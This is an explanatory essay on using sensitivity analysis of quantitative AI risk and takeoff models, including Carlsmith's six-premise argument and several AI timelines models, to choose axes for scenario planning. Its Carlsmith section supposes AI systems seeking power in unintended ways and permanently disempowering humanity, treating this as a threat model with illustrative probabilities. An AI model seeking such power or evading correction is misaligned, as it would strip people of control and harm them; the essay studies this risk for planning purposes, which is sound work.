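# Sensitivity analysis of AI risk and takeoff models as a way to choose scenario axes

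## Scenario axes, models and what a sensitivity analysis measures

Scenario planning helps an organisation prepare for the future without forecasting it. Analysts describe a handful of plausible futures, called scenarios, and the organisation works out how it would cope with each one. The oil company Shell made the practice well known. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes how Shell's planners wrote scenarios in the early 1970s that ranged from producer states restricting the oil supply to growth without a crisis. Shell's leadership had therefore already worked through a version of the 1973 embargo before it happened.

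Governments and research groups now write sets of scenarios about advanced AI. Much about AI is uncertain, and a set can vary only a few of the uncertainties. One way to choose them is to run a sensitivity analysis on a quantitative model of AI risk or progress, which means varying the model's inputs and ranking them by how much they change the result. The highest-ranked inputs become candidates for the uncertainties that the scenarios vary.

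### Why a set has few axes, and which ones planners want

A scenario axis is an uncertainty whose values distinguish the scenarios in a set. Abdelwahed and colleagues give a simplified version of the Shell exercise in which the two axes are whether the oil cartel holds together and whether the Middle East stays at peace. These produce four futures, including an embargo if there is war and the cartel is united, and continued growth if there is peace and the cartel is divided. *The future of AI* (2025), by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), places five scenarios on two axes, the speed of AI progress and the degree to which a single actor dominates development.

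The number of possible futures grows very fast with the number of axes. With n yes-or-no axes there are 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, so three axes give 8 and five give 32. The British Government Office for Science, in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), reports that it faced 32 combinations when it built its first set in 2023. CFG started from the nine yes-or-no parameters behind its two-axis picture, which give 512. Finer scales increase the number further. The Government Office for Science now scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations, and it published five scenarios. Readers can't plan for hundreds of scenarios, so most of what is uncertain about AI has to stay in the background, and the choice of axes largely settles what they will prepare for.

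Planners usually look for axes that are both uncertain and consequential. A consequential factor that is certain holds in every scenario, so it belongs in the common background. If a factor is uncertain but inconsequential, the scenarios on either side of it call for the same response. The Center for Scenario Planning, a research unit of the consultancy Roland Berger, plots factors on a grid by impact and uncertainty, and calls those that score high on both "critical uncertainties". The UN Development Programme has its teams pick two drivers of change by the same criteria.

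The ratings come from people in a workshop, which leaves them open to doubt. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that workshop participants consider only the factors they have time for, and that experts bring biases, such as favouring futures that feel familiar. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, a summary of work at the research organisation RAND, concede that a small set of scenarios chosen by traditional methods "can appear arbitrary or biased".

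Their alternative is to use a model to find the axes. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew the law that backs private insurers against very large terrorist attacks. RAND built a model of what the law would cost taxpayers and ran it over thousands of combinations of 17 parameters. Two parameters best separated the cases in which the law saved public money from those in which it did not: the likelihood of a large attack, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to compensate. RAND used these two as the axes of the chart it showed to policymakers. Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, had similarly used many runs of a simulation to find key scenarios for California's water supply.

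Sensitivity analysis is appealing because anyone can inspect the assumptions, change one and rerun the analysis, and because the ranking is calculated instead of voted on. It is less clear how much of the arbitrariness in choosing axes this removes.

### A model in one line

We can introduce the vocabulary with a very small model in which AI reaches some milestone once effective compute has grown by a certain factor. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training method gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles even with the same hardware.

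Let *g* be the gap to the milestone, counted in factors of ten. Let *h* be the yearly growth that comes from more and better hardware, and *a* the yearly growth that comes from better algorithms, both in the same unit. The number of years to the milestone is then

*T* = *g* / (*h* + *a*)

The parameters are *g*, *h* and *a*, the values that an analyst feeds in. The output is *T*, the result under study. The rest of the model is its structure, meaning which quantities it contains and how the equation relates them. Here the structure assumes that growth never slows and that hardware and algorithms advance independently. It also leaves out wars, laws and electricity shortages.

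The baseline is a set of central values, here *g* = 6, *h* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. With these values, the milestone arrives in six years.

But nobody knows *g*. An analyst might believe that *g* lies anywhere from 3 to 9 and *h* anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, and might leave *a* at 0.5 to keep things simple. A Monte Carlo simulation draws *g* and *h* at random from these ranges, computes *T*, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. If all values within each range are equally likely, the results fall between 2.4 and 12 years, with an average of about 6.1, and roughly 4% of runs exceed ten years.

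So far the analyst has learned how uncertain the answer is. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, call this step an uncertainty analysis. They reserve the term sensitivity analysis for the next step, which divides that uncertainty among the inputs. Modellers often mix the two up. Of the 280 papers they reviewed, all from a search for highly cited work on sensitivity analysis, 24 contained only an uncertainty analysis.

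The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one parameter at a time and holds the other at its baseline. Raising *g* from 3 to 9 increases *T* from 3 years to 9, a swing of 6 years. Raising *h* from 0.25 to 0.75 reduces *T* from 8 years to 4.8, a swing of 3.2 years. The gap, *g*, ranks first because it has the larger swing, so someone writing scenarios from this model would probably make "how far away is the milestone?" an axis.

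The swing combines the two ratings of the workshop grid into one number. A parameter produces a large swing if its range is wide (uncertainty) or if the output responds steeply to it (impact). The steepness comes mostly from the equation, but the analyst sets the range, so the procedure still depends on judgement, now at an earlier stage where it is easier to inspect but also easier to forget.

### Two families of AI models

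Multi-premise risk models split the path to an AI catastrophe into steps and multiply together the probability of each step given the earlier ones. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that people build highly capable autonomous systems, a 0.4 chance that such systems then seek power in ways nobody intended, and a 0.3 chance that humans then fail to correct them. The output is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3, or a little under 10%. The probabilities are the model's parameters, and the list of steps is its structure. The best-known example is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. The probabilities in these models are mostly judgements about events that have never happened, so there are no past frequencies to base a range on.

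Takeoff models compute how AI progress unfolds over time and output dates and durations. Takeoff is the transition from AI that automates part of human cognitive work to AI that far exceeds human ability, but writers define its start and end differently. CFG counts a takeoff as discontinuous if a leading developer goes from automating half of AI research and development to superintelligence in less than a month, whereas the Government Office for Science uses the phrase "taken off" for any future in which capability growth accelerates rapidly. The "takeoff durations" from two models can therefore measure different things.

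Many takeoff models use effective compute, as the one-line model does, and add a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research by doing part of it, and that research produces better AI. One is the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson designed at the funder Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI, the research group that coded it, summarizes 10,000 Monte Carlo samples in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* and calls the accompanying ranking of parameters a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

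Other models, including the AI Futures Model, also use the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The Government Office for Science cites figures from the evaluation organisation METR showing that the horizon for software tasks, at a success rate of around 50%, rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling roughly every three months. The measure is attractive to modellers because they can extrapolate such a trend, but the Government Office for Science warns that it covers particular tasks at partial reliability and does not imply the same autonomy elsewhere. Modellers still have to decide what horizon on these tasks would mean that AI can do a whole job, which adds another uncertain parameter to the model.

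### What the ranking depends on

A sensitivity analysis measures how a model responds to the ranges that someone gave it. It tells us about the world only so far as the model and the ranges do. With the one-line model, small changes in the set-up are enough to reverse the ranking:

| Set-up | Years when the gap *g* varies | Years when hardware growth *h* varies | Larger swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 to 9 | 4.8 to 8 | Gap |
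| Range of *g* narrowed to 5–7 | 5 to 7 | 4.8 to 8 | Hardware growth |
| Algorithmic growth always equal to hardware growth | 3 to 9 | 4 to 12 | Hardware growth |
| Output changed to the time from the milestone to another, two factors of ten further on | 2 throughout | 1.6 to 2.7 | Hardware growth |

Narrowing the range of *g* changes only what the analyst claims to know about AI. The ranking's dependence on the range is not a defect in itself, and Saltelli and colleagues put it first in their list of desirable properties. They say a good measure of influence should reflect how widely an input varies and how its probability is distributed. If measurements did place the gap between 5 and 7, it would be right to rank hardware growth higher. But when there is little evidence behind a range, a quantity's rank can merely reflect how confident its author was, since a less confident author chooses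 a wider range and so raises the rank.

The terrorism insurance case shows how much the results can depend on the range given to each input. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that a future Congress would pay the uninsured nothing. A sensitivity analysis that kept this assumption would have ranked the behaviour of Congress last, because a parameter fixed at zero cannot change any output. RAND varied the compensation from 0 to 100% of uninsured losses, and it became one of the two axes. RAND's range seems to me much the better one, but it was still a judgement. The analysts had little ability to predict what Congress would do, so they used the widest range possible. Modellers may also choose ranges less innocently. Saltelli and colleagues cite the economist Edward Leamer's suspicion that modellers "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs until the output is acceptable.

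The third row of the table changes the model's structure. It assumes that better algorithms come from experiments and that experiments need computing power, so slow hardware growth also slows algorithmic progress. The baseline and the ranges are the same as before, and *T* is still six years at the baseline, but the order flips. Saltelli and colleagues, drawing on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, argue that the system under study does not determine the model, and that different teams with the same data can build entirely different ones. More Monte Carlo runs would not reveal the effect of this choice, because every run uses the same equation. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists a separate technique for exposing structural choices, which is to give similar inputs to several models of the same system and compare their outputs.

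The last row uses the original equation and ranges and changes only the question. The distance to the first milestone, which ranked first for the date, has no effect on the time between the first milestone and the second. A ministry that wants to know when to be ready could therefore take different axes from the same model than one that wants to know how much warning it will get.

A sensitivity analysis cannot rank uncertainties that the model does not contain. Global cooperation is one of the Government Office for Science's six axes, but *T* = *g* / (*h* + *a*) has no term for it, so its absence from the ranking is not evidence that it matters little. Someone who takes axes only from the top of the ranking will leave cooperation out of the scenarios without having judged it unimportant.

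## Choosing the output and the input ranges

Before running a sensitivity analysis, an analyst has to decide what the ranking of inputs is for, which output to analyze, and how far to vary each input. In the one-line model, a different output, or a different range for a single input, changed which input ranked first, so these decisions deserve as much scrutiny as the calculation.

### What the ranking is for

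*Sensitivity Analysis in Practice* (Saltelli, Tarantola and colleagues, 2004), a textbook from the European Commission's research centre, points out that importance is not in itself a mathematical concept. If experts leave it undefined, they can rank the same model's inputs differently without any of them being wrong. Saltelli and colleagues therefore want analysts to decide on a purpose, which they call a setting, before choosing a method.

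They describe four goals for a sensitivity analysis. Factor prioritisation identifies the input whose true value, if known, would reduce the variance of the output most on average. Factor fixing identifies inputs that modellers can fix anywhere in their range with almost no loss of variance. Variance cutting identifies the smallest group of inputs that an analyst would have to fix to bring the variance below a target. In factor mapping, the analyst sorts the runs of a Monte Carlo simulation into two groups, such as acceptable and unacceptable, and identifies which inputs most affect the group a run falls into.

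An input can rank last for prioritisation and still be unsafe to fix. The textbook's example is *Y* = *X*<sub>1</sub> × *X*<sub>2</sub>², with *X*<sub>1</sub> between −0.5 and 0.5 and *X*<sub>2</sub> between 0.5 and 1.5. Learning *X*<sub>2</sub> alone does not reduce the expected variance of *Y*, because *X*<sub>2</sub> only scales *X*<sub>1</sub>, whose sign is still unknown. But 22% of the variance comes from the interaction between the two inputs, and fixing *X*<sub>2</sub> would remove it.

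Mapping is usually the right purpose for choosing scenario axes, because scenario writers want to know what separates futures that call for different plans. RAND's work on terrorism insurance was a mapping exercise in this sense. The online guide *Sensitivity Analysis* connects mapping with scenario discovery, the use of a model to find the conditions that lead to outcomes a decision-maker cares about. Fixing helps too, because it shows which inputs can go into the common background. Prioritisation gives a reasonable shortlist when nobody can say which results matter most, but it is better suited to planning research, where someone can measure the top input, than to scenario writing, where the writers usually have to accept the uncertainty.

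Whatever the purpose, the sizes of the importance shares matter as well as their order. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) gives an example in which three inputs have shares of 0.29, 0.69 and 0.02. It is worth collecting more data on the second, and the third can be held constant. If the shares were 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, one input would still rank first, but there would be no good reason to make it an axis and drop the other two.

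### A date, a duration or a probability

Saltelli and colleagues advise in the textbook that the output should be the answer the model is supposed to provide, which may differ from the number the program prints. AI takeoff models have many candidate outputs. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which accompanies the Full Takeoff Model, distinguishes the takeoff of AI capabilities from the takeoff of AI's impact on the world. Its main measure of capabilities takeoff is the number of years between AI being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to automate all of them. One of its measures of impact takeoff is the time it takes for yearly economic growth to rise from 5% to 20%. A shortage of factories and machines can hold back growth even when AI does a lot of cognitive work, so a parameter for physical capital could rank high when the output is the growth measure and low when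 it is the capabilities measure.

The same change can even push two outputs in opposite directions. Davidson notes that if we hold the requirements for training human-level AI fixed, a faster takeoff means human-level AI arrives later, because the weaker systems before it do less to speed up research.

We can extend the one-line model to compare three outputs. The gap *g* and hardware growth *h* keep their original ranges, and the second milestone, two factors of ten beyond the first, is now dangerous. Suppose researchers need *s* years with the systems at the first milestone to make the systems at the second safe, where *s* is anywhere from 1 to 3, and a catastrophe follows if they get less time. The numbers are again only illustrative.

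| Output | When *g* varies | When *h* varies | When *s* varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years to the first milestone | 3 to 9 | 4.8 to 8 | No effect |
| Years between the milestones | No effect | 1.6 to 2.7 | No effect |
| Probability of catastrophe | No effect | 17% to 70% | 0% to 100% |

A different input has the largest effect on each output. (For the probabilities, one input stays at each end of its range in turn while the others vary at random.) The distance to the first milestone has the largest effect on the date but no effect on the catastrophe, and the time that safety work needs does not affect either of the first two outputs.

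Published models divide up in a similar way. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the arrival of the automated coder, an AI that can replace all of a project's coders, mainly by extrapolating the time horizon. The time from there to superintelligence depends much more on how quickly AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The difficulty of making AI safe can't appear in a ranking of inputs for either output.

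### Yes-or-no outcomes

Scenario sets divide futures into categories, so the output is often a yes-or-no question, such as whether takeoff lasts less than a year. Using a yes-or-no output can change the ranking of the inputs even if the underlying quantity stays the same.

Suppose the output is whether the first milestone is more than ten years away. Raising *g* to 9 puts the milestone nine years away, and lowering *h* to 0.25 puts it eight years away. Neither input changes the answer on its own, so an analyst who varies them one at a time will score both at zero. But about 4% of the Monte Carlo runs exceed ten years, and all of them combine a large gap with slow hardware growth.

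A real model behaves similarly. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cuts the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model down to 8. Two of these move the predicted date most. One describes how quickly software improvements get harder to find, on a scale from 0.3 to 1. The other is how much more efficient AI software must become to raise the automated share of research from 50% to 73%. Even a value of 0.9 for the first gives a date of only 2034, and the second pushes the date into 2036 only if the required gain exceeds 37-fold, near the top of its range. METR concludes that a date after 2036 needs high values of both. A scenario of late automation would therefore have to combine the two, which separate bars on a chart do not show.

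The threshold chosen for the output also affects which inputs matter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, adjusts the model's results for things it leaves out. His adjustments raise the probability that superintelligence arrives within one year of an automated coder from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. He attributes the larger increase mostly to the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy, which takes time to have an effect. A scenario writer who defines "fast" as under a year could give chip production a minor role, but one who chooses three years probably should not.

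The analyst must also choose which runs to look at. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) distinguishes between what brings a result into a critical region and what matters once it is inside, and warns that the answers can differ widely. For example, the inputs that make a takeoff shorter than a year may not be the ones that determine whether it lasts one month or eleven. The first analysis helps to choose an axis, and the second helps to fill in the details of the fast scenario.

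### Where the ranges come from

Analysts can take a range from measurements, published estimates, physical limits or expert opinion. AI risk and takeoff models rely heavily on opinion. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". METR describes its assumptions as "basically educated guesses", drawn from other models and from asking around. Its range for the slowness of automation, one of the two most influential inputs in its model, starts at an efficiency gain of about 4.5-fold, but it notes that a colleague, David Rein, would start at about 8-fold.

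A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose AI reaches a milestone after *D* doublings of some measure of ability, and each doubling takes *T* months, so the milestone is *D* × *T* months away. Two forecasters agree on a baseline of *D* = 10 and *T* = 5, which gives 50 months, but are unsure about different things.

| | Range of *D* | Months when *D* varies | Range of *T* | Months when *T* varies | Larger swing |
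|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 8 to 14 | 40 to 70 (swing 30) | 4 to 6 | 40 to 60 (swing 20) | Number of doublings |
| Forecaster B | 9 to 11 | 45 to 55 (swing 10) | 4 to 7 | 40 to 70 (swing 30) | Doubling time |

A and B use the same equation and the same best guess, but their inputs rank in opposite order. A would write scenarios about how good AI must become to reach the milestone, and B would write them about how fast AI improves. If an editor merged their views by taking the widest range for each input, both swings would be 30 months, and neither forecaster thinks the inputs are tied.

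Other fields have the same problem. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke, 2018) cites a count of nineteen different distributions that researchers had, within ten years, given to climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. It also cites a test on a model called WARM, in which uncertainty about the input distributions changed which variable was most important in 22% of cases. The direction of an input's effect depends less on the choice of distribution than its rank does. If raising an input always raises the output, as with *D* and *T*, it does so whichever distribution is right.

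### One person's uncertainty and disagreement among experts

A and B each gave a range for their own uncertainty. An analyst could instead collect several experts' best guesses and use the range from the lowest to the highest. That range measures disagreement among the experts, and it can produce quite a different ranking of the inputs.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) has figures that let us compare the two. It forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. At the time, AI could complete 15-minute tasks at an 80% success rate. Lifland's best guess was that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 10 years, with an 80% interval from 1 month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's was 1.5 months, with an interval from 16 hours to 4,000 hours. Their joint estimate of the doubling time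 was 4.5 months, with an interval from 2.5 to 9 months.

The table below converts the horizons into doublings, assuming 2,000 working hours to a year and a constant doubling time. The forecasters' own model also allows the doubling time to shorten or lengthen, so the figures in the table are not their results.

| Source of the range | Doublings needed | Swing from doublings needed | Swing from doubling time |
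|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic's uncertainty | 6 to 14 | 36 months | 65 months |
| Lifland's uncertainty | 9 to 23 | 62 months | 106 months |
| Disagreement between their best guesses | 10 to 16 | 28 months | 0 months |

Ranking the inputs by either forecaster's own uncertainty would put the doubling time first. Ranking them by disagreement between the two forecasters puts it last, with no effect, because they gave a single estimate for it, even though they were very unsure of its value. Disagreement was also small when forecasters gave separate figures. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 4 months and Lifland's was 4.5, whereas the ends of the 2025 interval were 6.5 months apart.

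Ranking inputs by one forecaster's uncertainty shows which could most change that forecaster's mind about the date, while ranking them by disagreement shows what the experts are arguing about. Ranking by disagreement is useful if the scenarios have to serve readers from opposing camps, since each camp will find the future it expects. But it leaves out uncertainties that everyone shares, which an organisation also needs to prepare for, so disagreement alone seems a poor basis for choosing axes.

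Borgonovo and colleagues describe two ways to handle several sets of beliefs. The analyst can produce a ranking for each set, or weight the sets and mix them to get a single ranking. In the mixture, the output varies both because each expert is unsure and because the experts' beliefs lead to different results. It makes sense to produce the separate rankings first, because a mixture of A and B would hide that their rankings are reversed.

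### Percentiles, extremes and correlated inputs

Each range also needs a stated probability, and comparing inputs is fair only if all their ranges use the same percentiles. Suppose forecaster A's ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and A's beliefs about *T* follow a bell curve. If the range for *T* alone is changed to run from the 1st to the 99th percentile, it widens from 4–6 to about 3.2–6.8, and the swing grows from 20 months to 36. The doubling time then ranks above the number of doublings, although A's beliefs have not changed.

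The two are easy to mix by accident, especially when the estimates come from different places. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today and 20 for an automated coder, with the uplift minus one doubling every 5 months. Reaching an automated coder then takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Estimates of today's uplift vary a lot. A survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. With these values, the time to an automated coder ranges from 13 to 24 months. Kokotajlo also mentions 1.04 as "something like a lower bound". Using that as the low end increases the longest time to 44 months and roughly triples the swing.

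If the purpose is to map what leads to a rare disaster, an 80% interval may exclude the values that cause it. The analyst should sample the whole distribution, including the tails, instead of running the model only at the two ends. The guide *Sensitivity Analysis* warns that reducing a continuous input to its extremes can bias the estimate of its importance.

The examples so far also treat the inputs as independent, which may be wrong. Lifland and Jurkovic sampled the sizes of several remaining gaps in AI ability with a positive correlation, reasoning that if one gap proves hard to close, the others probably will too. With A's ranges, if *D* and *T* rise together, the milestone is between 32 and 84 months away. If a high *D* always comes with a low *T*, it is between 48 and 56 months away. The one-at-a-time swings are 30 and 20 months in both cases, so they don't show this difference.

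Correlation also complicates prioritisation and fixing. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) explains that fixing one input affects all the inputs correlated with it, so both purposes need new definitions, and specialised methods exist for this. In their textbook, Saltelli and colleagues suggest ignoring correlations while screening out unimportant inputs, then restoring them for the few that remain. Scenario writers should do both steps. If two top-ranked inputs nearly always move together, two of the four scenarios they produce will hardly ever happen, and a single axis for their common cause would serve better.

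## One-at-a-time analysis and tornado charts

Most of the swings reported so far came from one-at-a-time analysis, the easiest kind of sensitivity analysis to run and explain. Of the 280 papers that Saltelli and colleagues reviewed, 34% used one-at-a-time analysis, 41% used methods that vary the inputs together, and 25% had no clear method or no sensitivity analysis.

Saltelli's earlier estimate, in *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016), was much worse, with 96% of analyses failing to combine input values. That figure came from searching a large number of papers for the names of known techniques. This misses simple methods, such as plotting the output of many random runs against each input, so the hand count is probably more accurate.

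### The procedure

1. Set every input to its baseline value, run the model and record the output.
2. Move one input to the low end of its range, leave the others alone and record the output.
3. Move the same input to the high end and record the output again. The difference between the two results is the input's swing.
4. Return the input to its baseline and do the same for the next one.
5. Draw a horizontal bar for each input, from its lower result to its higher one, and stack the bars with the longest at the top.

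The stack narrows towards the bottom like a funnel cloud, so people call it a tornado chart. YHEC's *Tornado diagram* (2016), a glossary entry from a health economics consultancy in York, describes the two ends of an input's range as "plausible but extreme values".

A one-at-a-time analysis of a model with *n* inputs needs 2*n* + 1 runs, which is 13 for six inputs and 67 for the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model. A typical Monte Carlo simulation needs thousands. The results are also easy to interpret, because any change in the output must come from the one input that moved. Saltelli and colleagues add that modellers often trust their baseline and don't want to stray far from it, and that a model is more likely to crash when many inputs move at once. They see this as a reason to move the inputs together, because crashes expose errors in the model.

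### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe here is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. The systems he considers outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking or scientific research. They also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what they could gain from power over people.

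He splits the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The short names are added here.

| Short name | Premise | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 0.65 |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 |
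| Serious failure | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith released the report in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without new values for the individual premises. He asks readers to hold all the numbers "very lightly", and says that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Other people have given quite different numbers for the same premises, and *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* objects that splitting up the risk may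 bias estimates downwards.

A tornado chart also needs a range for each premise. The ranges below are illustrative and are not Carlsmith's. The table shows the chart, with the longest bar at the top.

| Premise | Range | Risk at the low end | Risk at the high end | Swing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment | 0.10–0.75 | 1.3% | 9.6% | 8.3 |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.15–0.70 | 1.9% | 9.0% | 7.1 |
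| Serious failure | 0.40–0.85 | 3.2% | 6.7% | 3.6 |
| Feasibility | 0.50–0.90 | 4.0% | 7.1% | 3.2 |
| Incentives | 0.70–0.95 | 4.5% | 6.1% | 1.6 |
| Catastrophe | 0.85–0.99 | 4.6% | 5.4% | 0.8 |

Disempowerment and alignment difficulty affect the result much more than the other inputs. A scenario writer could use them as two axes and get four futures by combining whether AI is easy or hard to align with whether people regain control after serious failures.

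The order of the bars can change if we compare only the parts on one side of the baseline. Serious failure has a larger swing than feasibility, but most of it lies below the baseline. Raising feasibility to its high end adds 2.0 points to the risk, while raising serious failure to its high end adds 1.6. Someone who mainly wants to know what could raise the risk should therefore compare the parts above the baseline.

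### Why the bars only restate the ranges

Let *Y*<sub>0</sub> be the baseline output, here 5.14%. Take any premise with central value *b*, low end *l* and high end *h*. Moving it to the high end replaces the factor *b* in the product with *h*, so the output becomes *Y*<sub>0</sub> × *h* / *b*. At the low end the output is *Y*<sub>0</sub> × *l* / *b*. Subtracting one from the other gives

swing = *Y*<sub>0</sub> × (*h* − *l*) / *b*

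For disempowerment this is 5.14 × (0.75 − 0.10) / 0.40, or 8.3 points, as in the table. The baseline output scales all the bars equally, so their order depends only on (*h* − *l*) / *b*, the width of each range relative to its central value. These relative widths are 1.63, 1.38, 0.69, 0.62, 0.31 and 0.15. One could therefore rank the premises from their ranges and central values alone, without running the model.

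So the chart contains no evidence about AI beyond what went into the ranges, and anyone who disputes the ranking has to dispute those ranges. Disempowerment ranks first because its range is 0.10 wider than that of alignment difficulty, and their central values are equal. If we gave it the same range as alignment difficulty, 0.15 to 0.70, the two would tie. The chart does make the ranges easier to compare by converting them into points of risk.

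The formula also gives larger swings to premises that the analyst thinks unlikely, because it divides by *b*. A range 0.4 wide produces a swing of 5.1 points around a central value of 0.40, but only 3.2 points around 0.65. Carlsmith writes that he hasn't thought very much about his last premise, which he puts at 0.95. Even if an analyst took that as a sign of complete ignorance and varied the premise from 0 to 1, its swing would be 5.4 points, less than the 7.1 for alignment difficulty. When premises are multiplied together, one with a high central value can hardly reach the top of the chart, however little anyone knows about it.

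### How a rank expires

Carlsmith put feasibility at 0.65 in 2021. AI has improved a great deal since then, and an analyst might now put it between 0.95 and 0.99, with a central value of 0.97. The swing for feasibility then falls from 3.2 points to 0.3, which moves it from fourth place to last. The baseline risk rises to 7.7%, and the other five bars grow by about half and keep their order. The catastrophe premise, previously last, now has a swing of 1.1 points.

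The other premises haven't changed, and feasibility is as necessary to the argument as before. Feasibility has only become less uncertain, so it belongs in the background shared by all the scenarios. If a writer had made it an axis in 2021, half of the scenarios would now describe a future that the analyst gives a 3% chance. New evidence can also lengthen a bar if it makes people less sure. A tornado chart should therefore include a date, and scenario writers should redo it before reusing old axes. With six premises and the formula above, that takes a few minutes.

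### Combinations that the chart leaves out

Every run used for the chart has at least five of the six premises at their central values, so the chart can't show what happens when several premises change at once.

Raising alignment difficulty alone to its high end adds 3.9 points to the risk, and raising disempowerment alone to its high end adds 4.5, for a total of 8.3. Raising both premises at once adds 11.7 points, taking the risk from 5.1% to 16.9%. The extra 3.4 points are an interaction, meaning the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another. Moving disempowerment across its whole range changes the risk by 3.1 points when alignment is easy (a difficulty premise of 0.15) and by 14.6 points when it is hard (0.70).

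With all six premises at their low ends, the risk is 0.2%, and with all six at their high ends, it is 38%. A reader who took the longest bar as the full range of the risk would put that range at 1.3% to 9.6%. Saltelli and colleagues found papers that made this mistake by reporting the lowest and highest one-at-a-time results as the uncertainty of the output. Carlsmith avoided it by putting in low-end and high-end estimates for the premises, which gave results from about 1% to about 40%. No bar in the chart reaches 10%, a figure he considered too low a year later.

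The 38% is an extreme case. If each high end is a 90th percentile and the analyst's doubts about the six premises are independent, all six would exceed their high ends only once in a million draws. But independence is doubtful, because the same mistake can affect several of Carlsmith's probabilities even though they are conditional. His 0.40 for disempowerment, for example, already assumes that serious failures have happened. Yet if controlling AI is harder than he thinks, then alignment difficulty, serious failure and disempowerment probably all deserve higher values. Moving those three together takes the risk from 0.3% to 22%. *Probabilistic One-Way Sensitivity Analysis* (Awotwe, Paulden and colleagues, 2016) makes the same criticism of standard tornado charts in health economics, which give biased results if the parameters are correlated.

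An analyst can detect interactions with a few more one-at-a-time runs. Borgonovo and Rabitti (2022), in *Screening*, start from two cases, a baseline and an alternative in which every input has a new value. They show that changing one input in the baseline case to its new value measures its effect alone. Changing that input in the alternative case back to its baseline value measures its total effect, including its interactions with all the others. The difference is the part due to interactions.

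We can try this with the high ends as the alternative. Raising disempowerment from 0.40 to 0.75 in the baseline adds 4.5 points. Lowering it back to 0.40 while the other five premises stay high reduces the risk from 37.8% to 20.1%, a drop of 17.6 points. About 13 of those points therefore come from interactions. Testing all six premises takes 14 runs.

### Dependence on the baseline

The chart also depends on the central values, even when the ranges stay the same. Suppose we raise the central value for disempowerment from 0.40 to 0.50. Its bar stays 8.3 points long because its range hasn't changed. But the bar for alignment difficulty grows from 7.1 to 8.8 points, because the runs that produce it now use a higher probability of disempowerment. Alignment difficulty now has the longest bar.

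The effect is limited in a product, because the relative width of a premise's bar depends only on that premise's range and central value. If we raised the central value for incentives, every other bar would grow in the same proportion. In models with other equations, changing a central value can change the order of the bars. In the one-line model of AI progress, *T* = *g* / (*h* + *a*), the gap *g* had a swing of 6 years and hardware growth *h* a swing of 3.2, with algorithmic growth *a* fixed at 0.5. If we fix *a* at 0.05 instead, the swings become 10.9 years for the gap and 12.5 for hardware growth, so the order reverses even though *a* has no bar of its own. The same dependence on the baseline appears in the AI Futures Model.

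### How little of the input space the runs cover

Saltelli and Annoni described the problem geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). Each combination of inputs is a point in a square if there are two inputs, a cube if there are three, and a higher-dimensional cube if there are more. If we rescale every range to a length of 1 and put the baseline at the centre, each one-at-a-time run moves at most ½ from it, straight towards a face. All the runs therefore lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, and none gets near a corner, where many inputs are extreme at once.

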